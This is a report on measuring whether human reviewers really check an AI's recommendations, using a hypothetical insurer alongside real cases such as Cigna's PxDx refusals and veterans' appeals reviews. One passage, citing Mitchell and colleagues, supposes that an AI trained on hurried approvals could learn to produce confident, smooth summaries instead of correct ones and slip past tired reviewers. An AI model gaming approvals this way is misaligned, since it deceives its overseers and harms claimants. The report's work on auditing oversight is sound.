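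In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, and could question a chatbot freely before giving a final answer. The chatbot's original answer was wrong on one of the four questions, so people who always accepted it would have scored 75%. Their accuracy instead rose from 55% to 71%. On the question the chatbot had got wrong, 72 of the 192 answered correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. An overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 18% of their answers to the other three questions wrong.

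In 20 of those 72 catches, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation and did not openly contradict it later. The insurer would have the same problem if its reviewers can ask the AI follow-up questions, because the AI might correct a planted error when asked about it. The auditors therefore need to save the conversation and exclude cases in which the AI corrected itself.

Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

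Participants in the other study had much more time. The 106 paid freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All of them saw the AI's answer and its reasoning, and half also received an AI-written list of points to look up. The group with the list was 73% accurate, and the group without it was 74% accurate. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help a non-expert.

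Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. This included participants who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. A participant who confirmed a few true statements in the AI's reasoning could take them as support for a false conclusion. A claims reviewer might do the same after confirming the AI's descriptions of the pipe, the floor and the repair bill, without asking how long the pipe had leaked. These studies used AI models from 2023, but a better model would give people more true statements to confirm.

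Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. Their average accuracy was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their individual results varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but the results suggest that seeing the AI's answer can make strong and weak reviewers score more alike, so an insurer that wants good blind reviewers should test how well they work alone.

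### A fresh decision on the same claim

For a blind second review, a computer draws a random sample of decided claims, including ones where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. If managers chose the claims, they would probably pick the ones that already looked doubtful. The second reviewer receives the file as it stood when the first reviewer decided, without the recommendation, the AI's summary, or the first reviewer's decision and notes. The two must not discuss the claim. If the insurer already hides the recommendation on some ordinary claims, it can mix the second reviews among them so nobody knows which claims are being audited.

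Suppose the insurer reviews 1,000 claims this way. In the invented results of the hiding experiment, decisions were wrong on 2.8% of claims when reviewers saw the recommendation and on 6.2% when they didn't. The original decisions would be wrong on about 28 claims and the blind ones on about 62. If the mistakes were independent, both reviewers would be wrong on about 2 claims, so they would disagree on about 86 (26 + 60).

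An insurer that counted every disagreement as the first reviewer's mistake would report an error rate of 8.6%, three times the true rate. Someone therefore has to adjudicate the 86 disagreements. The adjudicator should see both decisions and the reasons for them, in random order and without the reviewers' names, and should be able to call the plumber. She should also be able to find both decisions defensible, for instance when they differ only on the value of a floor.

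The overall agreement rate of 91.4% sounds high, but its meaning depends on how often people would agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures how much two reviewers agree beyond chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers agree on 91.4% of claims. If each pays 70% of claims, they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each pays 95%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.09.

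Schlicker and colleagues used this procedure when two of them independently sorted participants' written comments into categories. Their kappa was 0.54 to 0.56, which they call moderate, before they discussed and resolved their differences. Discussion helps people reach an agreed answer, but the insurer should calculate kappa from the decisions they made before talking.

A noise audit extends the idea by giving the same cases to many people. In their book *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe one at an insurance company, where underwriters and claims adjusters independently put a money value on the same invented cases. Their figures differed far more than the company's executives had expected. An auditor can measure such a difference by dividing the gap between two people's figures by the average of the two. If one reviewer values a ruined floor at $8,000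 and another at $12,000, the gap is $4,000, or 40% of the $10,000 average.

A noise audit doesn't require a correct answer, which makes it useful for questions of value. For the same reason, it can't detect a mistake that everyone shares, so the insurer should leave the recommendation out or compare the results with and without it.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The longest test of second review on real decisions comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals. Its judges, about 90 at the time of the research, decide appeals over US veterans' benefits, mostly for disability. A veteran who loses there can go to an independent court, which may reverse the decision or remand it (send it back for the Board to reconsider).

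In *Quality review of mass adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases. For almost 15 years, the Board randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions for review by full-time staff attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. Because the selection was random, the unreviewed cases form a fair comparison group.

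The review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or the court sent cases back. The estimates were precise, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. Yet the Board used the same programme to calculate an accuracy rate that it published and presented to Congress. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), that rate was between 91% and 95% for more than a decade. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three-fourths of them.

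The three-fourths figure covers only the passed decisions that veterans appealed, so it doesn't give the defect rate for all passed decisions. Veterans who won everything they asked for had no reason to appeal, and those who lost were more likely to appeal if they or their lawyers saw a flaw. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, estimated that veterans appealed about 10% of the Board's decisions in 1999 and 2000. If that share still applied, the court sent back about 7.5% of the decisions the attorneys had passed and never examined the other 90%.

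Even so, the published accuracy is hard to reconcile with the court's decisions. The attorneys found errors in 5–9% of drafts. Adding the decisions they passed but the court later returned brings the total to at least 12–16%, even if every unappealed decision was sound.

Comparing the attorneys' and the court's findings on the same decisions avoids much of the selection problem. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did in those decisions. The attorneys' low rate of objection also helps explain why the review had so little effect. If they objected to fewer than a tenth of the drafts, more than nine-tenths went out as the judges had written them.

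### The incentive to define error narrowly

The attorneys' review was not blind, because they looked for errors in the judge's finished draft rather than deciding the appeal themselves. They also worked for the organisation whose accuracy they were measuring. Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because each error the attorneys recorded lowered the Board's accuracy rate. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by the same researchers (Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues), argues that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress. David Ames, who had run the review office, told Stanford News that its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

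Changing what counts as an error can change an accuracy rate even when the decisions stay the same. In 2002 GAO criticised the Board for understating its accuracy by counting errors of format, such as grammar and spelling, that would not lead the court to return a case. Without them, its accuracy for 2001 would have been 92% instead of 87%. Leaving out spelling mistakes is reasonable, but an organisation that chooses what counts as an error could also leave out errors that matter.

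Two decades later, the rules for serious errors were still narrow. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, explains that the Board's attorneys looked only for "undebatable" errors. A majority of the review team, as well as its chief, had to agree before the team could report an error to the judge, who could ignore it. The Board didn't track whether judges corrected the errors. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

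Between 2019 and 2022, the court wholly or partly remanded over 80% of the cases that veterans appealed. The Board objected that many of these remands were settlements that no judge had examined, and that the most common reason, an inadequate explanation, was too vague to be a fair test. But court officials told GAO that such settlements generally involve an admission that the decision contained an error or needed more information. A remand still doesn't show that the veteran should have won.

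The Board has since changed some of its procedures. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), GAO's updated record of the audit, reports that more than one official now takes part in the accuracy calculation, and that judges must say in writing whether they accept the attorneys' corrections. The Board refused to study how consistently its judges decide, arguing that judges should be independent and that cases differ. Remands are apparently as common as before. *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, by the law firm CCK Law, reports that the court still returns about 80% of the Board decisions it reviews.

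### Combining the methods and checking the checkers

Planted errors are better for judging individuals. The insurer can give each reviewer 50 or 100 known errors, while a random sample of 1,000 claims contains only about 20 AI errors for all 40 reviewers together. But a planted error can test only for a fault that the auditors thought of. If the AI has started to misread a new type of policy, nobody will have built a test claim about it, and a reviewer could score 90% on the planted errors while approving all the new mistakes.

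A blind second review can reveal such mistakes because it uses real claims and errors. It also lets the insurer estimate the AI's error rate, which isn't possible with planted errors. It misses mistakes that both reviewers make, because the adjudicator sees only the claims on which they disagree. The insurer can reduce this problem by having specialists thoroughly investigate a random sample of the agreements, but shared mistakes may be so rare that a small sample contains none.

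The second reviewers also need checking, and planted errors are a practical way to do it. If the auditors put the same slow-leak claim in both queues but leave the recommendation out of the second reviewers' version, they can measure how often each group finds the fault. The insurer should also assign second reviews at random, so it can notice a second reviewer who almost never disagrees with the original decision.

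Adding a third and fourth layer of reviewers would not solve the problem if they all had the same training and the same reasons to keep the reported error rate low. The Board's weaknesses came to light because an independent court reviewed some of the same decisions. The insurer has no such court for most of its claims. It could pay an outside specialist to investigate a sample of cases, some where reviewers disagreed and some where they agreed, and let the specialist define what counts as an error before seeing the results. It could also have the accuracy rate calculated by someone whose bonus doesn't depend on it.

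## How can drift be told apart from a change in the AI or the cases?

Suppose the insurer's override rate falls from 2.4% to 1.2%. Before the fall, the AI was wrong in 2% of escalated claims, and reviewers caught 70% of its errors and wrongly rejected 1% of its correct recommendations. Several explanations are consistent with the equation that connects the four rates. The table shows three, with the missed errors under each for a year of 100,000 claims.

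| | AI error rate | Catch rate | False override rate | AI errors missed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 2% | 70% | 1% | 600 | 98.4% |
| Reviewers stop noticing errors | 2% | 11% | 1% | 1,780 | 97.2% |
| The AI improves or the claims get easier | 0.3% | 70% | 1% | 90 | 98.9% |
| Reviewers demand more evidence before rejecting | 2% | 49% | 0.2% | 1,020 | 98.8% |

The override rate is 1.2% in each of the last three rows, but missed errors range from 90 to 1,780. Having supervisors re-examine the rejected recommendations could show whether reviewers were demanding more evidence, but not whether they had stopped noticing errors or the AI had improved. Supervisors would uphold about 83% of the rejections if reviewers were demanding more evidence, compared with 59% before. They would uphold about 18% if reviewers had stopped noticing errors and 17% if the AI had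 improved, because in both cases few of the rejected recommendations would contain real errors.

### How quickly a chart reveals a fall

A control chart plots a figure such as the monthly number of overrides, with a line at its usual level and limits three standard deviations above and below that line. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL, a stable process crosses these limits by chance about once in 370 points.

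Together, the 40 reviewers decide about 8,300 claims a month and override 198 recommendations. The standard deviation is about 14, so the lower limit is about 156. If the override rate halves, the count drops to about 100 and the chart shows it in the first month. One reviewer decides about 208 claims a month and overrides 5 recommendations, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Her lower limit would be below zero, so even a month with no overrides would not count as unusual.

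The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls from month to month. To detect a fall in overrides, the insurer calculates

S(this month) = the larger of 0 and [S(last month) + k − overrides this month]

The sum S starts at zero. The reference value k lies between the usual monthly number of overrides and the number the insurer wants to detect. S grows in months with fewer than k overrides and shrinks in months with more. The insurer investigates when S reaches a limit h.

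For a reviewer who usually rejects 5 recommendations a month, the insurer might set k at 4 and h at 10. If she rejects 2, 3, 1, 4, 2 and 1 over six months, the sum goes 2, 3, 6, 6, 8, 11 and triggers an alarm in the sixth month, even though no single month would have looked alarming.

The software company SAS advises choosing k and h so that the average wait for an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short after a real shift. With these values, a reviewer whose habits don't change would set off a false alarm about once in 40 years, or about one a year across all 40 reviewers. A reviewer whose override rate halves would set off an alarm after about seven months on average. If she had stopped noticing errors, she would have missed about 26 by then.

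The insurer can shorten the wait by starting the sum above zero at risky moments, such as when a new AI version is installed. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* notes that this "head start" helps detect an early shift sooner and has little effect when nothing has changed. Starting at 5 would cut the average wait from seven months to about four.

CUSUM also helps detect small changes in the whole group. If the group's catch rate fell from 70% to 62%, overrides would drop by about 14 a month, or one standard deviation. An ordinary control chart would take 44 months on average to detect this, while a CUSUM with typical settings would take about 10. The same fall in one reviewer's catch rate would remove one override every three months, which no chart could detect in a useful time.

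### Giving reviewers the same cases again

An alarm doesn't show why the rate changed. To find out, the insurer can have reviewers judge a fixed set of past claims, called anchor cases, at regular intervals. It keeps the documents, the summary and the recommendation unchanged, so a change in the decisions can't come from the claims or from a new AI version. If reviewers still catch 70% of the errors in the anchor cases while their override rate on current claims halves, the AI or the claims have probably changed.

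Exam boards use a similar method because a marker who becomes stricter during the season treats later candidates unfairly. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, studied 16 trained raters who marked writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. At the end, the raters marked the first day's work again. A statistical model separated each rater's strictness from the quality of the writing. For 10 of the 16 raters, strictness differed significantly between the first and last days, while chance alone would produce about one. Marking old work again can also reveal a shift that all raters share.

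Claims reviewers may remember an old case, especially an unusual one. To avoid this, the insurer can randomly divide a large pool of anchor cases into sets and give each reviewer a different set every quarter. The group then covers the whole pool each quarter, but nobody sees the same claim twice. If each of the 40 reviewers judges ten claims per quarter on which the AI's recommendation is wrong, the margin of error on a change in the group's catch rate is about 6 percentage points, though ten claims are too few to judge any one reviewer.

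Anchor cases work for questions of value too. If reviewers valued a set of ruined floors at $10,000 on average last year and value the same floors at $11,000 now, their standard has changed, even if nobody can prove which figure is right. The insurer has to remove claims from the anchor set when a new policy wording or court ruling changes their correct answer.

It can also run each new version of the AI on the anchor cases to check whether the AI has improved. The developers must keep these cases out of its training data, or the new version may do better on them than on fresh claims.

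### A steady supply of planted errors

Planted errors can reveal one reviewer's drift much sooner than her override rate can. Suppose each reviewer receives 50 planted errors a year and the insurer looks into anyone who misses six in a row. A reviewer who catches 70% would miss six in a row by chance about once in 39 years, so the insurer could expect about one false alarm a year among all 40 reviewers. A reviewer whose catch rate had fallen to 11% would miss six in a row after about nine planted errors, or a little over two months. With about the same number of false alarms, the CUSUM of her overrides would take seven months to detect the change.

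This works only if the planted errors stay equally hard to catch. If the auditors get better at disguising slow leaks, the catch rate will fall even though the reviewers haven't changed. The auditors should therefore replace old test claims gradually and use old and new ones side by side for a while.

A big improvement in the AI creates another problem, because most of the errors a reviewer sees would then be planted. At an error rate of 0.3%, she would see about seven real errors a year and 50 planted ones. The planted errors might keep her more alert than the AI's own errors would.

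### Introducing a new version in stages

If the insurer gives all 40 reviewers a new AI version on the same day, it can't separate the version's effect from that of a storm or a new manager at around the same time. It can instead divide the reviewers at random into four groups of ten and switch one group each month.

A group of ten reviewers normally rejects about 50 recommendations a month, and the other thirty reject about 149. If the new version halves the override rate, the first group's count falls to about 25 in the first month while the others' stays near 149. If the claims have changed for everyone, the others' count also falls, to about 75. This comparison requires the insurer to keep assigning claims at random across all the groups during the switch.

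The first group might reject fewer recommendations because the new version is more accurate, or because its summaries are more persuasive. To separate these explanations, the insurer can run both versions on every claim, show the reviewer only one, and have specialists decide the claims where the versions disagree. The difference between the two error rates depends only on those claims, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on the others.

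Another comparison uses a few reviewers who never see the AI's recommendations. In the invented results of the hiding experiment, reviewers without a recommendation disagreed with the AI on 7.6% of claims. If the AI error rate fell from 2% to 0.3%, their disagreement would fall to about 6.2%. If the AI and the claims stayed the same, it would stay at 7.6%, however careless the other reviewers became. But telling 7.6% from 6.2% reliably takes about 5,600 claims before the change and as many after it, and each set is more than two people could review in a year.

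### Judges and patent examiners

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Stevenson's study of more than one million criminal cases found that the law significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, according to a summary in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017). These changes then eroded as judges drifted back to their old habits. An evaluation of only the first few months would have overestimated the law's lasting effect. The return to old habits wasn't necessarily a mistake, since missed court dates and pretrial crime had also increased.

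With each promotion, a US patent examiner gets 10% to 15% fewer hours per application, according to Wasserman's written answers to the Senate. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners over their careers and found that after promotions they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. Because the study followed the same people through a series of promotions, lasting differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the change.

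Promotion also comes with experience, however, and an experienced examiner may need less time. Frakes and Wasserman caution that separating the two effects is very difficult. If the insurer wants to raise its daily target for claims, it can avoid this problem by raising the target for randomly chosen groups of reviewers at different times, as with a new AI version.

### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

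The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months or so before the introduction, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the AI in the three months after it. The 6-percentage-point fall has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and it remained after the researchers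 adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, didn't change.

The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

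The cause is also uncertain because doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had it. That gap could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if the patients or working conditions had changed. All four centres adopted the AI, so there was no group of doctors without it for comparison.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 mm.

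| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| All | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% |

The overall change from before to after has a margin of error of about 3 points, so a lasting fall as large as the one in Poland is unlikely. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI use had ended, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. So any loss may be temporary. The Norwegian doctors' work without AI also spanned many months, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss, particularly among inexperienced doctors.

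Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, used CUSUM to follow doctors at one centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without it, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the AI arrived got better. In both this study and the Polish one, doctors worked without AI while their centres were still using it, so the timing of the test can't fully explain why the results differ. Developers of the AI system belonged to the research team, according to an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

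In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention rather than lose ability. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend more effort on exposing every part of the bowel. That shift becomes dangerous if the AI fails and nobody has kept up the skill of spotting polyps without it. They recommend practicing regularly without AI and measuring performance separately with and without it. In a reply published with the letter, the Polish researchers said their study offered hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

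The insurer can use the claims with hidden recommendations both to give reviewers practice and to measure how well they work without the AI. If reviewers become less accurate on these claims but are just as accurate as before when they can see the AI's recommendations, they may have lost a skill they will need when the AI fails.

### An experiment on repeated exposure

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose an experiment that would separate these changes. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use it. They define four effects, which can be measured in accuracy:

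immediate effect = first-time users with AI − people who never had AI

habituation effect = long-term users with AI − first-time users with AI

global effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

skilling effect = long-term users after losing AI − people who never had AI

Suppose reviewers who never had AI are 94% accurate, first-time users 97%, long-term users 96%, and long-term users who lose the AI 91%. The immediate effect is 3 points and the habituation effect is −1, so the AI still improves accuracy by 2 points after long use. But the skilling effect is −3, so these reviewers have become worse at working alone. A simple comparison of reviewers with and without AI would show only the 2-point gain.

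To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign people to always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. In any month, the experiment would then include new users, long-term users, people who have just lost the AI and people who have never had it. They would all work in the same conditions, so a storm season would not affect the comparison.

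The design needs many people. With 12 monthly periods there are 24 schedules, so each would have only one or two of the insurer's 40 reviewers. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, the design needed a minimum of between 175 and 3,678 decision-makers to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising case by case, depending on how strongly past exposure affected them. The insurer could use quarters instead of months, which would give eight schedules of five people, but differences between individuals would still make the results imprecise.

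Case-by-case randomisation, such as hiding 10% of recommendations, needs fewer people but has the bias that Raji and Liu described, if reviewers agree with the AI more as they see more of its recommendations. Wang and Baiocchi calculate that a long experiment would then underestimate the AI's effect on accuracy by

share of claims hidden × (2 × AI accuracy − 1) × increase in agreement from full exposure

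If the AI is right 98% of the time and agreement rises by 10 points, hiding half of the recommendations gives a bias of 4.8 points, and hiding 10% gives about 1 point. These results come from mathematics and simulations, with no new data on real people. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that decision-makers don't influence one another and that the AI stays the same throughout, so updating the insurer's AI during the experiment would complicate the results.

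### The argument that oversight erodes itself

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what is happening, so they are least prepared to step in when the machine fails.

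Their paper is a position paper with no new data. It cites research on automation, a study of brain activity during essay writing with AI, and developers' accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive while supervising coding agents. This evidence makes the argument plausible, but none of it measures whether the same people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of supervising it. The colonoscopy studies come closer to measuring this, but their results conflict.

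Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to AI agents as well as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often as part of a long plan. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. Only repeated measurement could show whether people adapt well enough.

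They suggest watching for a decline in how often people disagree with an agent, which may be a sign of growing acquiescence. By itself, this measure has the same ambiguity as the insurer's override rate, because people should also disagree less with an agent that has improved. They also propose planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining, which would help resolve the ambiguity.

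Mitchell and colleagues also describe how reviewer drift could change the AI. If developers train a system on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simple summaries over correct ones. At the insurer, the AI error rate could then rise while the catch rate fell. If these changes offset each other, the override rate might hardly move. The insurer can guard against this by training the AI on claims that specialists have investigated rather than on ordinary approvals.

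### When fewer overrides are an improvement

The earlier calculation of the best threshold implies that reviewers should reject fewer recommendations as the AI gets better. If the AI's error rate falls from 2% to 0.3% and a missed error is still about four times as bad as a wrong rejection, the careful reviewer's catch rate at the best threshold falls from 70% to about 45%, with a false override rate of 0.15%. Her override rate should fall from 2.4% to about 0.3%.

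Her catch rate would be much lower, but the insurer would be better off. Across 100,000 claims, reviewers working this way would miss about 165 AI errors instead of 600 and wrongly reject about 150 correct recommendations instead of 980. If the insurer insisted on a 70% catch rate, reviewers would wrongly reject hundreds more correct recommendations.

Reviewers are justified in being less suspicious only if the AI has improved, and only for the types of claim where it has. A new version may be excellent on hail damage but no better than the old one on slow leaks. The insurer should therefore measure the AI's error rate for each type of claim and tell reviewers the results, so they don't have to rely on their own impressions.

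Wang and Baiocchi describe three ways in which people may change as they use an AI. With growing automation bias, they agree more with the AI's recommendations, whether correct or wrong. With alert fatigue, they agree less with both kinds. With calibrated reliance, they agree more with correct recommendations and less with wrong ones.

Automation bias and calibrated reliance can both lower the override rate, because most recommendations are correct. Suppose the insurer's reviewers raise their catch rate from 70% to 75% and cut their false override rate from 1% to 0.4%, while the AI error rate stays at 2%. Their override rate falls from 2.4% to 1.9%, even though they have improved on both measures.

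## Do review times, written reasons and approval logs show whether review was real?

Planted errors and blind second reviews take months to set up, but most organisations already have logs that record when a reviewer opened a case, what she clicked and how long she took. An auditor can sometimes use these logs to prove that nobody examined a file, but not to prove that somebody did.

### Review time

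Suppose the file on the ruined kitchen floor contains 3,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to read it, and someone who skims four times as fast needs three minutes. A reviewer who decides 20 seconds after first opening the file can't have read it.

The shortest plausible time depends on what the reviewer has to look at. A reviewer may be able to settle a hail claim in 40 seconds from a photograph and one line of the policy. Timestamps can also understate review time. A reviewer who reads ten files in the morning and submits all ten decisions after lunch may appear to have spent a few seconds on each. Before questioning anyone, the insurer should add up all the time each file was open and check for phone calls or printed documents.

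A long review time is weak evidence that the review was real, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. She may also have worked hard and still deferred to the AI. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who spent about 20 minutes researching each question became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong.

### Cigna's bulk refusals

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, were refusing claims after extremely short reviews. Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") software checks each test or treatment on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If there is no match, the software marks the claim for refusal and a Cigna doctor signs off. According to internal records, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of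 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 refusals took about 10 seconds.

The number of refusals per doctor supports the same conclusion without relying on the 1.2-second figure. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Even if she had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, she would have had less than 10 seconds per claim.

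One of the claims Cigna refused was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a patient's deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. This suggests that a proper reading of the file could have changed the original decision. But this is one case, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

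Cigna says the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and only matches codes, without AI or algorithms. It also points out that patients have already had their treatment and that their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. The 94% figure doesn't show whether review was real, because Cigna's doctors handle only the claims that don't match. Cigna's better defence is that the rule is simple. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses, comparing codes may be enough to decide a claim, but in that case the doctor's signature adds nothing to the decision.

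Patients who sued Cigna in California argue that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the judge rejected Cigna's view that an algorithm may decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. On a motion to dismiss, a court has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order doesn't establish how the doctors actually worked. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

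An average review time, however extreme, doesn't show what happened to a particular claim. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about Cigna's PxDx system because the evidence indicated that it had never handled their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a particular letter and that these patients' files contained no such letter, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary.

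When the two sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) in August 2026, two named patients remained in the case and the trial was scheduled for November 2027. The patients' lawyers proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 to file their arguments for representing everyone affected. Another group of patients is suing Cigna over PxDx in Connecticut.

### Documents, edits and runs of approvals

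A log of opened documents is often more useful than review times, because a reviewer can't use a report she never opened unless the AI's summary describes it. With planted errors, the insurer can calculate the most she could have caught. If she opened the report in 12 of 20 planted leak claims, she could have caught at most 12. The insurer can't apply the same limit to ordinary claims, because a skilled reviewer may open few reports but choose the suspicious ones.

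A reviewer can open a document without reading it. The log may also record too many openings, because some systems open every attachment automatically, or too few, because some show attachments in a preview.

If the AI drafts the decision letter, the insurer can count the reviewer's edits. A corrected amount or policy clause is fairly good evidence that she compared the draft with the file, but a punctuation change isn't. An unedited letter alone doesn't show whether she checked it, because most drafts need no correction.

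Repeated wording is a weak signal too, unless the facts also repeat, as they did in Judge Daugherty's cases.

Long runs of approvals are common when errors are rare, even though they look alarming. A reviewer who rejects 3.2% of recommendations would average about three runs of at least 100 approvals a year by chance. The table shows how often the insurer should expect longer runs among all 40 reviewers.

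| Approvals in a row | At a 3.2% override rate | At a 2% override rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 | 5 a year | 35 a year |
| At least 300 | 1 in five years | 5 a year |

A run of 300 approvals justifies checking some of a reviewer's files if the reviewer had an ordinary mix of claims. After a hailstorm, most claims are simple and all reviewers reject fewer recommendations, so the same run may not be a sign of rubber-stamping.

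### Targets that produce deference

Managers can cause the pattern that an auditor would blame on a reviewer. Debby Day worked at Cigna as a medical director, a doctor who decides whether the company will pay for care. She reviewed cases that nurses had recommended refusing or were unsure about. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, report that a monthly spreadsheet allotted four minutes to a request for advance approval of treatment and gave each doctor a score. They found a formula that reproduced 87% of the scores:

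score = (cases decided × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

A doctor who spends eight minutes on each four-minute case scores 50%. Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70%, or an average of no more than 5.7 minutes on such cases. The formula doesn't measure whether the decisions were right.

Day said she was slow because she checked the nurses' work. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck scan as unnecessary, but the patient had an injured hip and needed a hip scan. Day said some colleagues kept pace by pasting in the nurse's wording for the refusal and moving on. She and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close". On the spreadsheet, a doctor who did this would look more productive than Day.

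Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said that it does not allow doctors to rubber-stamp refusals. It said that the four minutes was an average rather than a limit, that the spreadsheet was mainly for planning staff numbers, and that the reporters' formula may be inaccurate. It also argued that pressure for speed would favour approvals, because refusals take more work. Another former Cigna doctor disagreed, because the nurses had already drafted the refusals. The speed of each decision depends on what someone else has already prepared, so an AI that drafts its recommended decision makes it quicker for the reviewer to agree.

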